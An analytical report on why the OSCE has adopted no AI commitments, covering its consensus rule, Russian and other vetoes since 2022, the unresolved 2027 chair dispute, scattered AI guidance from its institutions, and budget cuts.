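# Limits on the OSCE's role in AI governance: consensus, money and the war in Ukraine

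## What the OSCE is and how its AI output compares with that of other organizations

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) is a regional security body of 57 countries, based in Vienna. Its participating States include the United States, Canada, Russia, Ukraine, every member of the European Union (EU) and the five former Soviet republics of Central Asia. The organization observes elections, runs field missions and gives governments that distrust one another a permanent forum for talks. It has held conferences and run projects on artificial intelligence (AI), but has produced nothing comparable to the EU's AI law or the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

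The OSCE grew out of the Cold War. On 1 August 1975 the leaders of 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Helsinki Final Act. The Act's ten principles, listed in *OSZE Schweiz 2026* (2026) by the Swiss foreign-policy think tank foraus, include sovereign equality, the renunciation of force, the inviolability of borders and respect for human rights. The organization was then called the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, and for about fifteen years it was a series of meetings without a permanent staff. Summits in Paris and Budapest in the early 1990s turned it into a lasting institution with a secretariat and an office for free elections, according to the OSCE's own history. It took its present name in 1995.

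The Final Act is not a treaty. To keep it from becoming one, its signatories wrote into it that it was not eligible for registration as a treaty with the United Nations. Its commitments are politically binding, meaning that states have promised to keep them but no court can enforce them. The same is true of the commitments the participating States have made since.

OSCE work falls into three "dimensions": politico-military, economic and environmental, and human (human rights and democracy). Much of the politico-military work consists of confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are agreed steps, such as sharing information or naming a contact point, meant to lower the risk that one state misreads another's actions. The OSCE has sixteen CBMs for cyberspace, and they illustrate its legal character. The OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security* describes them as non-binding, but all 57 participating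 States have made a political commitment to follow them.

The highest regular decision-making body is the Ministerial Council, the yearly meeting of foreign ministers. Between those meetings, the Permanent Council, made up of the states' ambassadors in Vienna, makes the decisions. Both councils decide by consensus, which gives each of the 57 states a veto. Many of the Permanent Council's decisions are procedural. On 26 March 2026, for example, it adopted Decision No. 1527, on the agenda and timetable of a conference with the OSCE's Asian partners, according to the OSCE's *Journal of the 1559th Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2026). A separate Forum for Security Co-operation deals with military matters. One state chairs the organization each year, and Switzerland holds the post until the end of 2026. According to SHR Monitor, a site that follows the OSCE, the chairing state's foreign minister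 travels to crisis spots, and the Chair also brokers the budget and key appointments and runs the weekly Permanent Council.

The OSCE has three autonomous institutions, which work under their own mandates on democracy and human rights, media freedom, and national minorities. It also has a Parliamentary Assembly of members of national parliaments, which adopts resolutions that do not bind governments.

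### What the other organizations have produced

The EU's AI Act is the most strictly binding law of the group. It entered into force in August 2024, and regulators can fine companies that break it. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems (for example in hiring or policing) and of general-purpose models. The bans began to apply in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models that August. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Any company that places a system on the EU market must comply, including American developers, whose government had no vote on the Act.

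The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle, though they have some choice in how they apply this requirement to private companies. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The United States helped negotiate the text and signed it on the first day, but it must also ratify the treaty to become a party. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine.

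The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They are a recommendation without legal force, and call for transparency, robustness and accountability, among other things, from governments and developers. They carry weight because the OECD keeps a public database of national AI policies and reports on how governments implement the principles. The United States adheres to them. Russia is not an OECD member, but in 2019 it joined the other G20 governments in endorsing AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

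The United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, without a vote, from a draft by the United States. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which is to publish a yearly assessment of the evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties to be held in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can impose anything on a state. The American position has since hardened. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, while Russia voted in favour.

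| Organization | Main AI output | Legal force | Whom it covers | Russia and the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act (2024) | Binding law, with fines | Companies and public bodies active on the EU market | Neither is a member; US firms selling in the EU must comply |
| Council of Europe | Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Treaty | States that ratify | US signed; Russia is outside |
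| OECD | AI Principles (2019, revised 2024), with monitoring | Recommendation | OECD members and other adherents | US adheres; Russia does not |
| United Nations | General Assembly resolutions, scientific panel, Global Dialogue | Not binding | All 193 member states | Both are members; US opposed the panel's appointment |
| OSCE | Digital-economy and anti-corruption texts (2018, 2020) that do not name AI | Politically binding at most | All 57 participating States | Both take part |

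The OSCE does well only in the last column of the table. It and the UN are the only organizations listed in which both Russia and the United States have a seat, and the OSCE is much smaller than the UN.

### What the OSCE's adopted texts contain

The texts that come closest to AI date from two Ministerial Council meetings, in Milan in 2018 and in Tirana in 2020.

The broadest is the OSCE's *Declaration on the Digital Economy as a Driver for Promoting Co-operation* (2018). In fourteen paragraphs, the ministers recognize that digital change brings growth as well as "new or enhanced security threats and challenges". They want more dialogue on security, chiefly on money-laundering, the financing of terrorism, and the security of information technology in private firms. They also list areas for co-operation, from competition and labour standards to digital government. In the one paragraph that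 comes close to technology governance, they acknowledge that rapid advances may require states to update their laws and policies, in conformity with international law and human rights commitments. The declaration sets no timetable for these updates and does not specify which technologies they should cover. It does not mention AI, although several participating States already had national AI strategies by December 2018.

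On the same day, the ministers adopted a companion decision on training and jobs, the OSCE's *Human Capital Development in the Digital Era* (2018). Participating States should help workers through the transition to "increasingly automated and digital economies", promote retraining, and look into the social protection of people in new forms of employment. The word "automated" is the closest reference to AI in any of these texts. Unlike the declaration, the decision gives the OSCE's staff a task. They are to assist states that ask for help, within existing mandates and available resources, which are typical terms for the organization.

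Two years later, in the decision *Preventing and Combating Corruption through Digitalization and Increased Transparency* (2020), the OSCE's ministers called on states to take fourteen kinds of measure. Several involve software, such as digital procurement records, secure electronic identification and digital tools for the early detection of corruption. A government could well use machine learning for early detection, but the decision addresses the risks of doing so only through general references to human rights, domestic law and the protection of personal data.

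All three texts treat digital technology as a means to growth or clean government, and they belong to the economic and environmental dimension. Agreement was probably easier there than in the human dimension, where a decision on the safety of journalists was the first since 2014, according to the OSCE's account of the Milan results.

Later meetings have not filled the gap, as far as their published results show. The OSCE's *Thirty-Second Meeting of the Ministerial Council* (2025) contains two decisions. One closed the Minsk Process, the OSCE's long-running mediation between Armenia and Azerbaijan, and the other set the date and place of the next meeting. In her opening speech, Elina Valtonen, the Finnish foreign minister who then chaired the organization, reviewed a year of work in all three of its dimensions. She discussed hybrid threats, cybersecurity and media literacy, but did not mention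 AI. The next meeting, in Lugano, ended on 4 December 2026, and the headline of the OSCE's (2026) closing announcement was about a call to preserve the organization's "ability to act".

The OSCE's 57 governments have probably never adopted a decision devoted to AI. Some of the evidence is indirect. Federica Onori, an Italian parliamentarian, has been the Parliamentary Assembly's special representative on AI since September 2025, and she spent her first months asking OSCE departments what they were doing. Her *Report of the OSCE PA Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described AI as already part of OSCE programmes, "albeit in a decentralised manner". As standards for its use, she cited existing human rights commitments, democratic oversight and the rule of law. She cited no OSCE text on AI, though she would have had every reason to if one existed.

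Switzerland made "anticipating technologies" a theme of its 2026 OSCE chairpersonship and held a conference in Geneva in May, with more than 200 participants from 50 participating States. The Swiss OSCE Chairpersonship's *Anticipating Technologies* (2026) recommends, among other things, that states "build a coherent OSCE approach on emerging technologies" and that the organization develop dedicated capacities in the field. These recommendations imply that the OSCE still lacks both. They are the Chair's own, and the participating States did not negotiate them and are not bound by them.

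One decision of 2026 is a partial exception. The Economic and Environmental Forum, a yearly OSCE meeting, took up the Swiss theme in Prague in September. The participating States had to agree to hold it, and the EEAS's *EU Statement in response to the report by the Co-ordinator* (2026) shows that the EU was still hoping for consensus in March. A speaker in Prague called the agreement to meet "a clear demonstration" of common ground (OSCE, 2026). The decision to hold the Forum may well name AI, but agreeing to hold a meeting is much weaker than making a commitment on how states develop or use the technology.

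The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly has gone further than the governments. At its 2024 session in Bucharest, it adopted a resolution on AI and the fight against terrorism that stresses international co-operation on emerging technologies (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, 2024). Such resolutions express the view of parliamentarians, and no government has to act on them, although outsiders sometimes mistake them for OSCE policy.

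### How much the mandate explains

The OSCE's design partly explains its record on AI. Its founders built it for dialogue on security. It cannot pass laws, has no single market to regulate, and does not write technical standards for testing products. Even if its members had stayed on good terms after 1990, nobody would now expect it to produce an equivalent of the EU's AI Act.

People who speak for the OSCE's AI work tend to describe its role in these terms. In the *UK statement to the Swiss OSCE Chairpersonship Conference* in Geneva, the British government's tech envoy, Sarah Spencer, spoke of responsible governance and dialogue through the OSCE. Onori told a London conference that "enacting law merely for the sake of it does not help" and that the focus should be on monitoring, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *OSCE PA Special Representative Federica Onori calls for co-ordinated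 parliamentary oversight* (2025). Novak, another of the Assembly's special representatives, called for forward-looking regulation in a speech reported in the Assembly's *To ensure beneficial use of AI, forward-looking policies and regulations are needed*. He singled out mainly EU and Council of Europe initiatives.

The 2020 anti-corruption decision is a successful example of this division of labour. The ministers acknowledged the existing work of the UN, the Council of Europe and the OECD, and urged states that had not yet joined the UN Convention against Corruption to join it. They also offered the OSCE as a place to exchange experience. The OSCE did not need to write its own convention. A text on AI could follow the same pattern at little cost.

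The OSCE's mandate explains well why its AI output differs from the EU's, and fairly well why it differs from that of the Council of Europe, whose main business is writing treaties. It explains much less of the difference from the OECD and the UN General Assembly, because their AI texts are not law either. The OSCE could have adopted a politically binding declaration of principles on AI at any time since 2018, but it does not seem to have done so. Its ministers did adopt a declaration on the digital economy, a subject on which the EU and the OECD were also far better equipped.

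The OSCE's mandate is a reason for it to do more work on military AI. It was set up partly to provide military transparency, and the other regional organizations have largely left military AI out of their work. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence. At the UN, the scientific panel and Global Dialogue are confined to the non-military domain, though the General Assembly discusses military AI in separate resolutions. According to the Chair's summary, the AI panel at the Geneva conference discussed early warning and conflict analysis, and how AI might help the OSCE's own diplomats with both. The session did not take up military AI.

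## How the consensus rule and the war in Ukraine block decisions

The *Rules of Procedure of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe* (2006) set out how the OSCE makes decisions, and any OSCE text on AI would have to follow the same procedure.

### From draft to decision

The Chair, any participating State or any group of states can propose a decision, but OSCE staff and members of the Parliamentary Assembly cannot. They may comment on a draft that directly concerns them if the chairperson of the meeting invites them to, but the Rules bar them from drafting. Onori, the Assembly's special representative on AI, would need a government to put forward an AI text for her.

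The proposing state sends its draft in writing to the chairperson of the relevant council, who circulates it to all 57 states. The chairperson must then make sure that all of them discuss it, usually in a committee or working group, before it comes up for adoption. Those bodies meet in private and keep no official records, so a draft can fail there without the public learning of it. If the draft passes this stage, the chairperson puts it on the agenda of the Permanent Council. When the decision is for ministers to make, the Permanent Council forwards the draft without adopting it.

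States adopt decisions at the final meeting by consensus, not by vote. The Rules define consensus as "the absence of any objection expressed by a participating State", and do not require an objecting state to give reasons. An absent state does not count as objecting, so a state cannot block a decision by walking out. The chairperson can also propose a "silence procedure", which sets a deadline. If no state objects in writing before then, the decision stands. Proposing an amendment has the same effect as objecting.

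A state that will accept a text but dislikes part of it may attach an interpretative statement. SHR Monitor describes this as a way to join the consensus while recording a particular reading of the decision. The OSCE publishes the statement with the decision, but the state remains bound by the commitment. Russia and Ukraine both attached statements to the OSCE's Rules of Procedure. In its statement, Russia called the Rules a "useful, even if modest, step" in reforming the organization. If the OSCE adopted a text on AI, a government might use such a statement to record that it does not read the principles as covering its armed forces.

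### The exceptions to consensus

The best-known exception to the consensus rule dates from 1992, when Yugoslavia was breaking apart. Ministers in Prague agreed that they could act without a state's consent if it was guilty of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments. The Russian arms control scholar Andrei Zagorski writes in *A Contested Consensus Rule* (2022) that states used this "consensus minus one" procedure only once, to suspend Yugoslavia that same year. The procedure allows only declarations and other political steps outside the offending state's territory, not enforcement.

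The OSCE could not use consensus minus one to reach an AI agreement. The procedure sets aside the objection of a state that has broken an OSCE commitment, and the OSCE has no commitments on AI. It also sets aside only one state's objection, so a single ally of that state could still block the text.

Under the Moscow Mechanism, a human rights procedure dating from 1991, one state with the support of at least five others can have experts investigate another state, even without its consent. Zagorski notes that Turkmenistan in 2002 and Belarus in 2011 refused to co-operate with such missions. Since the invasion of February 2022, Ukraine's supporters have used the mechanism several times to investigate Russia's conduct. The experts assess a country against commitments it has already made, so they could perhaps examine a government's use of facial recognition against protesters, but they could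 not write a new rule on the technology.

Some participants have proposed letting a qualified majority take practical and administrative decisions. Zagorski asks how large the majority would have to be, and whether states that voted no would have to help pay. Amending the consensus rule would itself require consensus, and the Swiss Chair of 2014 concluded that a change was unrealistic.

### What states have blocked since February 2022

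Russia's first major veto after the invasion ended the OSCE's largest field operation, the Special Monitoring Mission, which had kept unarmed civilian observers in Ukraine since 2014. The mission's mandate needed regular renewal, and it expired on 31 March 2022 after Russia refused to extend it. The OSCE's project office in Ukraine closed three months later for the same reason. In November 2022 the OSCE started a donor-funded Support Programme for Ukraine, which does not need a mandate from all 57 states.

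The large yearly human rights conference in Warsaw stopped before the invasion, when Russia withheld its consent in 2021. Under the Rules, an "OSCE meeting" needs a consensus decision on its time, venue, theme and agenda. The Rules also allow a Chair to hold a conference without any decision, provided that it is open to all participating States and is not called an OSCE meeting. Poland, which held the chair in 2022, used this provision to hold a substitute conference in Warsaw that autumn, and later Chairs did the same. Documents from such events are not OSCE documents. The Swiss conference in Geneva in May 2026, which discussed AI, was probably held this way, since its recommendations are the Chair's alone.

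Estonia wanted to chair the OSCE in 2024, but Russia blocked it. The states settled on Malta, which is neutral, about a month before the term began.

The states also struggled to agree on senior appointments. The terms of the Secretary General and the heads of the three autonomous institutions ended in December 2023, and the states could agree only to extend them by nine months. All four posts were then vacant from September 2024 until ministers filled them in Malta that December. Vindobona's *OSCE Ministerial Council in Malta* (2024) described the meeting's decisions as "groundbreaking", which suggests that expectations had become low.

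These workarounds kept discussions and some projects going, but an OSCE agreement on AI would have to be a commitment for all 57 states, and none of the workarounds can create one.

### The dispute over the 2027 chair

Under the Rules, ministers should normally choose a Chair two years before its term starts. Cyprus applied in December 2024 to chair the OSCE in 2027. A year later, Türkiye had still not joined the consensus, diplomats told SHR Monitor. *Ministerial Council lays bare the OSCE’s mounting challenges and struggle for relevance* (Stephanie Liechtenstein, 2025) reported that ministers meeting in Vienna on 4 and 5 December 2025 failed to agree on a Chair, so the problem passed to Switzerland.

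The Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, called a special meeting of the Permanent Council on 19 November 2026. He proposed agreeing on the Chairs for 2027 to 2029 together, in what the OSCE (2026) called a package. With a package, a government may accept a Chair it dislikes in one year to get the Chair it wants in another.

Accounts of the package differ. *Switzerland to propose Austria-Norway-Kazakhstan trio to break OSCE chairmanship deadlock* (2026), published by the news site EUalive on the morning of the meeting, named Austria, Norway and Kazakhstan. *Armenia, Azerbaijan and four other countries seek OSCE chairmanship* (2026), from the Armenian outlet PAN.am, relayed a later report by Rapporteur that the package consisted of Armenia, Azerbaijan and either Austria or Norway. The later version is more likely to be right, because EUalive wrote before Cassis presented anything.

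Sources also differ on how many states offered to serve. Cassis listed six candidates in Lugano. La Télé's *Conseil ministériel de l'OSCE* (2026), a Swiss news agency report, names only four: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Austria and Norway. Ticinonews' *Il nodo sulla presidenza mette a rischio il futuro dell'organizzazione* (2026) names the same four. These are also the countries in Rapporteur's version of the package, so the shorter list probably leaves out Cyprus and Georgia because the Swiss plan did.

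Most of the six faced some resistance. 刘 (2026), writing for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *欧安组织轮值主席国难产 各方分歧难解*, cites a Reuters report for the objection to Azerbaijan.

| Candidate | Reported difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Armenia | None reported | |
| Austria | No objection reported, but it sits on the UN Security Council in 2027 and 2028 | EUalive |
| Azerbaijan | Some Western states question its human rights record | 刘 |
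| Cyprus | Türkiye opposes it | PAN.am |
| Georgia | EU countries object to its democratic backsliding | PAN.am |
| Norway | Russia has not expressed support, and generally opposes Chairs from NATO | PAN.am, EUalive |

The Swiss government said on 19 November that a large majority of states backed its proposal, according to Noovo Info's *L’OSCE clôt sa conférence annuelle sans accord sur sa future présidence* (2026). "However, a majority is not yet a consensus," Cassis told the ministers in Lugano. Under majority voting, the proposal would presumably have passed.

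The Lugano meeting of 3 and 4 December 2026 did not produce a Chair for 2027. The American and Russian foreign ministers stayed away, as they had from the Vienna meeting the year before. Attention then moved to Norway as a possible Chair. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said that Norway would serve in 2027 or 2028 if the conditions were right and the appointment formed part of a wider agreement (Teige, 2026, *Norway Is in the Running to Lead the OSCE*). Consultations were to continue in Vienna the following week (Ziegler, 2026, *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country*).

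The Swiss state secretary Alexandre Fasel warned at the close of the meeting that without a Chair there would be no Permanent Council, no decisions and no dialogue. The OSCE has never started a year without a Chair. The Rules largely support his warning, because the Chair convenes the Permanent Council, prepares its agenda and submits drafts to it for adoption, and the Rules have no provision for a substitute.

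He may have overstated the case about dialogue, though. The Forum for Security Co-operation, which handles military matters, has its own chair, which rotates among the states three times a year in French alphabetical order. The Rules do not require an OSCE Chair for the Forum to meet, so states might still be able to discuss military AI there if they wanted to.

Only ministers or heads of state can name a Chair. If ministers do not meet again, they can decide in writing, but the Permanent Council must first recommend the decision and the Chair must then allow at least five days for objections. For a decision to take effect by 31 December, the letter opening that period would have to go out by 26 December.

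According to Ticinonews, the "agreements" at Lugano covered subjects including the security implications of emerging technologies, managing risks in time of conflict and preventing torture. The item on risks resembles an appeal described by Teige, in which Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom urged states to explain their military activity through existing channels. The technology item was probably also a joint statement by willing states, in which case it does not commit the others.

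### Russia's case for consensus

Russia defends the consensus rule because it would lose most votes if decisions were made by majority. EU and NATO members, together with countries associated with them, make up almost 70 per cent of the participating States by Zagorski's count. Smaller states outside the alliances also value the rule because it gives them leverage they have nowhere else. In 1983 Malta held up the closing document of a conference in Madrid for weeks, and the other 34 states considered endorsing the text in separate statements before Malta gave way. Moscow has not always defended the rule. In 1973 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, threatened to abandon it, also because of Malta.

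A good argument for consensus, independent of Russia's interests, is that a government that has agreed to a text cannot later call it someone else's rule. Zagorski notes that states have regularly used this argument against countries trying to escape their commitments. According to Müller's *Interpretative Statements at the Permanent Council*, the most frequently cited merit of consensus is that states more strongly support decisions to which they have consented. This matters more in the OSCE than it would in the EU because no court enforces OSCE commitments.

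Russia takes the consensus principle further than most states. In 2010 it proposed that all OSCE conflict prevention and crisis management should be based on consensus decisions. At the Malta meeting in December 2024, its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, accused the West of not respecting consensus and of abusing the human rights mechanisms, SHR Monitor reported. He also objected to Western governments funding projects "without any consultation with other countries". These complaints are partly about ways of working around consensus, so any new workaround gives Russia more to object to.

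Russia also objects to how much attention the OSCE gives Ukraine. In Vienna in 2025, according to Liechtenstein, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Grushko accused the organization of an "across-the-board Ukrainisation of its agenda". The war does dominate ministerial meetings. Liechtenstein writes that the vast majority of states have condemned Russia at every one since 2022, although the United States did not join them in 2025. A European security organization could hardly treat a war between two of its participants as a side issue, and Russia started that war. Grushko told a Russian news agency in Lugano that the OSCE would eventually die unless the West changed course.

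None of these objections is about technology, and Russia has backed AI initiatives at the G20 and the UN. Its vote on an OSCE text might depend more on whether it wanted the organization to look useful than on the wording. A text based on human rights would be harder to adopt than one on, for example, military risk.

### Consensus with and without a war

In December 2025 the Finnish Chair, Elina Valtonen, said that Russia's war had "hampered the work of the Organization", according to the OSCE. It has, but other organizations have reached agreements on AI under a unanimity rule, or with both Russia and Ukraine present.

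Requiring everyone's agreement does not by itself prevent a text on AI. The OECD also decides by mutual agreement, and its members adopted AI principles. Its rule is somewhat looser than the OSCE's, because a member can abstain and the text then applies only to the others. The larger difference is that the OECD's members are mostly friendly with one another and do not include Russia.

Governments on opposite sides of the war can accept the same text on AI. In March 2024, two years into the full-scale war, Russia, Ukraine and the United States all let the UN General Assembly's first AI resolution pass without a vote. But the Assembly can always vote if consensus fails, so a government that objects often loses, as the United States did over the scientific panel. In the OSCE, a single objection stops a decision, which gives governments a reason to withhold consent to gain something else. Of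 the organizations compared earlier, only the OSCE gives a veto to governments on both sides of the war.

States also block decisions over disputes other than the war. Kosovo Online's *OSCE 50 years after the Helsinki Act remains blocked due to violations* cites Türkiye's opposition to Cyprus as evidence that other territorial disputes are just as obstructive. In the summer of 2020, before the full-scale invasion, objections that began with Azerbaijan and Tajikistan left the OSCE's four top posts empty for months.

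The war has not stopped every decision. In December 2025 ministers closed the Minsk Process after Armenia and Azerbaijan reached a peace deal in Washington that August. The two countries most concerned wanted the closure, and nobody else had much to gain by refusing. In 2026 the states also agreed on two budgets. Fasel called this proof that they could act responsibly despite their differences, Corriere del Ticino reported in *L'OSCE saluta Lugano senza presidenza, «in gioco c'è tutto»* (2026). These decisions ended old business or kept the organization running. A declaration on AI would be a new commitment, which is harder to agree on, though a short and general one might place little burden on any government.

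Vetoes are least convincing as an explanation for the years before 2022. Russia and the West were already at odds over Crimea, but OSCE states still agreed on the digital-economy and anti-corruption texts of 2018 and 2020. No veto of an AI draft is publicly known, from those years or since. A draft may have been blocked in a closed committee, or diplomats may not have written one because they expected it to fail. It is also possible that no government cared enough to propose one.

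A ceasefire in Ukraine would make Russian consent more plausible, but American consent would remain uncertain. In Vienna in 2025, the US representative, Brendan Hanrahan, said the United States would continue participating only if the OSCE cut its budget. He also insisted that the organization "revert to its core functions", which he described as securing peace in Europe and engaging Russia. A proposal on military AI could be written to fit those functions, but a general declaration on AI and society probably could not.

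## How AI work is divided among OSCE institutions and paid for

The OSCE's 57 states have not agreed on a text about AI, but several OSCE offices have published guidance on it under standing mandates the states gave them years ago. These mandates do not guarantee funding, because all 57 states must approve the OSCE's core budget, the Unified Budget, each year. They did not agree on one for any year from 2022 to 2025.

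### Who works on AI

The Representative on Freedom of the Media, whose Vienna office warns governments when they put pressure on journalists, has issued some of the most detailed guidance on AI. Its policy manual, *Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression*, covers the automated systems that online platforms use to remove posts and decide what each user sees. The manual advises states to require transparency from platforms and assessments of how these systems affect human rights. According to the OSCE, the office has since built an online hub for policymakers around the manual, with a list of dos and don'ts.

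The Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR) in Warsaw, best known for observing elections, works on how AI affects freedom of thought. Its policy brief *Freedom of Thought and AI* (2026) examines how AI-driven information feeds, and neurotechnologies that read or influence brain activity, could interfere with what people think. It recommends that states require human rights impact assessments throughout the life cycle of an AI system, set up ethical oversight, and hold an inclusive public debate. These recommendations are far more specific than anything the OSCE's governments have adopted together.

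The third autonomous institution, the High Commissioner on National Minorities in The Hague, is not known for work on AI. Its most relevant publication is probably the 2019 Tallinn Guidelines on National Minorities and the Media in the Digital Age.

Each unit in the Secretariat works on AI as it relates to its own subject. In March 2024, the counter-terrorism unit and the media freedom office held an expert seminar in The Hague with the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute. The OSCE (2024) reported that thirteen experts discussed how extremists already exploit AI and how police and civil society could use it without violating human rights. The organizers sought advice for the OSCE's own training and policy guidance, and the seminar produced no request to governments.

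The anti-trafficking office published *New Frontiers* in 2024 with the Regional Support Office of the Bali Process, an Asia-Pacific forum on migration and trafficking. The paper describes how criminals could use generative AI to recruit and exploit victims, and urges governments to prepare. The Secretariat's cyber staff mainly help states carry out the sixteen cyber confidence-building measures, none of which mentions AI.

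The Secretariat's youth work included a three-day Winter School on AI in Geneva in December 2025. Staff from ODIHR and the media freedom office led sessions, according to the OSCE. The OSCE published the participants' proposals as *Recommendations on human rights compliant and ethical use of AI* (2026). These are the views of 24 young professionals and carry less weight than an institution's own guidance. Field missions have also published some work, including *The Role of Independent Institutions and Civil Societies*, on the control of AI from the standpoint of human rights and free expression.

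The Parliamentary Assembly has made the most direct call for legislation. In its 2024 resolution on terrorism, it urged states to strengthen national laws on the development, deployment and use of AI to prevent terrorists and violent extremists from misusing it, while protecting privacy and personal data (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly). Novak said in the Prague speech that other resolutions from the same session included recommendations on AI in health care, education and the green transition (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly).

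Tine Novak, a Slovenian member of parliament, was the Assembly's first special representative on AI. Its president appointed him in August 2024 to follow developments and propose policies and guidelines, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence*. His successor, Onori, lists in her February 2026 report the areas in which OSCE offices already use AI, including anti-corruption work, early warning, support for law enforcement, and the analysis of energy and climate data. OSCE staff told her that people should stay in control of such systems. She had also issued a public statement on AI-enabled abuse of women and children. The report is mainly meant to keep parliamentarians informed and promote discussion, and it contains no specific recommendations to governments.

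### Publishing without consensus

The heads of the three autonomous institutions decide what guidance to issue within their mandates. A government that dislikes ODIHR's brief on freedom of thought can complain about it in the Permanent Council but cannot veto its publication. The Parliamentary Assembly passes resolutions by majority vote, so no single delegation can block them.

The Secretariat has less freedom. According to the OSCE's *Office of the Secretary General*, the Secretary General acts under the Chair's political guidance, and the communications section must ensure that its publications and press releases do not conflict with consensus decisions. These constraints probably do little to restrict work on AI, because there is no consensus decision on AI to contradict and staff can treat a seminar on extremists' use of AI as ordinary counter-terrorism work.

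These arrangements have kept AI work going while the governments were deadlocked, and they are also why the results are not binding. ODIHR can recommend mandatory impact assessments, but no state has promised the others that it will require them.

Guidance can still influence a government that wants advice, though other governments can ignore it. ODIHR's *Human rights and new technologies* describes work with states, experts and civil society to promote safeguards and human oversight. ODIHR also has a unit that comments on draft laws, which gives it a way to bring its views on AI into national legislation.

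### Who co-ordinates the work

The Chair is formally in charge of co-ordinating AI work, because the OSCE's *Structures and institutions* gives the chairing state overall responsibility for the organization's activities and the task of co-ordinating them. But the next Chair may not share Switzerland's interest in technology, and the OSCE seems to have no permanent AI office or organization-wide AI strategy.

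Onori's visit to Vienna illustrates the problem. She called for a comprehensive approach to AI and met at least six offices and units, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *OSCE PA Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence advances co-operation on AI governance*. Her mandate allows her to liaise with such offices, but she has no authority over them.

The Secretariat has no section or adviser to co-ordinate work on AI, though it has them for some other subjects that cut across its departments. Its gender section has eight posts and a core budget of €405,900, and the Secretary General's office has an adviser on youth and security.

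### How the budget works and who blocked it

The Secretary General outlines the next year's programme around June and presents a full budget proposal in the autumn. The states negotiate it, largely in a finance committee, and the Permanent Council adopts it by consensus. With the budget, the Council approves a post table, which lists the core jobs in every office by title and grade. The 2026 table, for example, lists two cooks in the Dushanbe office. A new core post for an AI specialist would therefore need the consent of all 57 states.

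When the states cannot agree on a budget, the OSCE keeps running on monthly allotments based on the last one they approved. Natika Kantaria (2026) calls these "provisional twelfths" in *Consensus or Collapse?*, a policy brief for the Stimson Center. The last approved budget, for 2021, was €138,204,100, or about €11.5 million a month. The allotments did not keep up with prices, and extra spending needed separate approval from the states.

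In October 2025, Secretary General Feridun Sinirlioğlu told the ambassadors in *Unified budget proposal Presentation to the Permanent Council* that the Secretariat was about €2.1 million short for the year and might be unable to pay for energy and basic computer services. In some parts of the organization, 20 to 30 per cent of posts were vacant.

The OSCE had also built up large cash surpluses, which Italy complained about the following March. The surpluses probably arose because managers could not freely move money from vacant posts to unpaid bills. Sinirlioğlu asked the states to separate the post table from the budget so that the head of each office could decide where to use staff. This would also make it easier to assign someone to AI.

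Several states had vetoed the OSCE budget over the years. Russia did so mainly because of disagreements over ODIHR's activities, according to *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* (Liechtenstein, 2026). Armenia and Azerbaijan blocked it over the OSCE's work on Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory they had fought over. The 2025 agreement to close the Minsk Process removed that obstacle.

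At the Vienna ministerial meeting in December 2025, the United States then demanded budget cuts of more than 10 per cent. An aggregated news report, Particle News' *OSCE ministerial ends with no joint decision as US issues reform ultimatum*, put the demand at roughly €15 million. The United States also wanted a shift towards field missions, and said it would reassess its participation if the OSCE had not met its reform demands by the end of 2026. The budget agreement may therefore not have ended the threat.

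None of these disputes was about AI. The OSCE's AI work suffered from them because it depends on the same budget.

### The settlement and its value in real terms

On 19 March 2026 the Permanent Council adopted a budget of €123,081,500, which was €15.1 million, or 10.9 per cent, below the 2021 budget and close to what Washington had asked for. Sinirlioğlu had proposed a 16.6 per cent increase over 2021, to about €161 million. Much of the increase would have raised the pay of local staff in field missions, some of whom earned 50 or 60 per cent of what UN staff earned in the same place.

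The OSCE (2026) announced that more than 100 of its roughly 2,000 staff would have to leave. EU governments put the loss at 405 full-time-equivalent positions in their statement on the budget, recorded in the OSCE's *1558th Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2026). The second figure is probably higher because many of the abolished posts were already vacant. The EU governments called the budget "far from perfect" but better than having none.

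The cut is much deeper after inflation. Sinirlioğlu put Austria's accumulated inflation at 27.4 per cent over the years without a budget, as of October 2025. At that rate, the OSCE would have needed about €176 million in 2026 to buy what €138.2 million bought in 2021. It received €123.1 million, a loss of about 30 per cent in real terms. This estimate is rough because just over half of the budget goes to field operations in countries where prices and wages have moved differently.

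The OSCE (2026) announced that the states adopted the 2027 budget on 27 November 2026. Fasel said in Lugano that they had not approved a budget so early in 20 years, Corriere del Ticino reported. Russia's ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, said the budget is €123.2 million, only 0.1 per cent more than in 2026, according to the Russian state agency ПРАЙМ's *Бюджет ОБСЕ на 2027 год принят консенсусом, сообщил Полянский* (2026). With almost any inflation, that is another cut in real terms.

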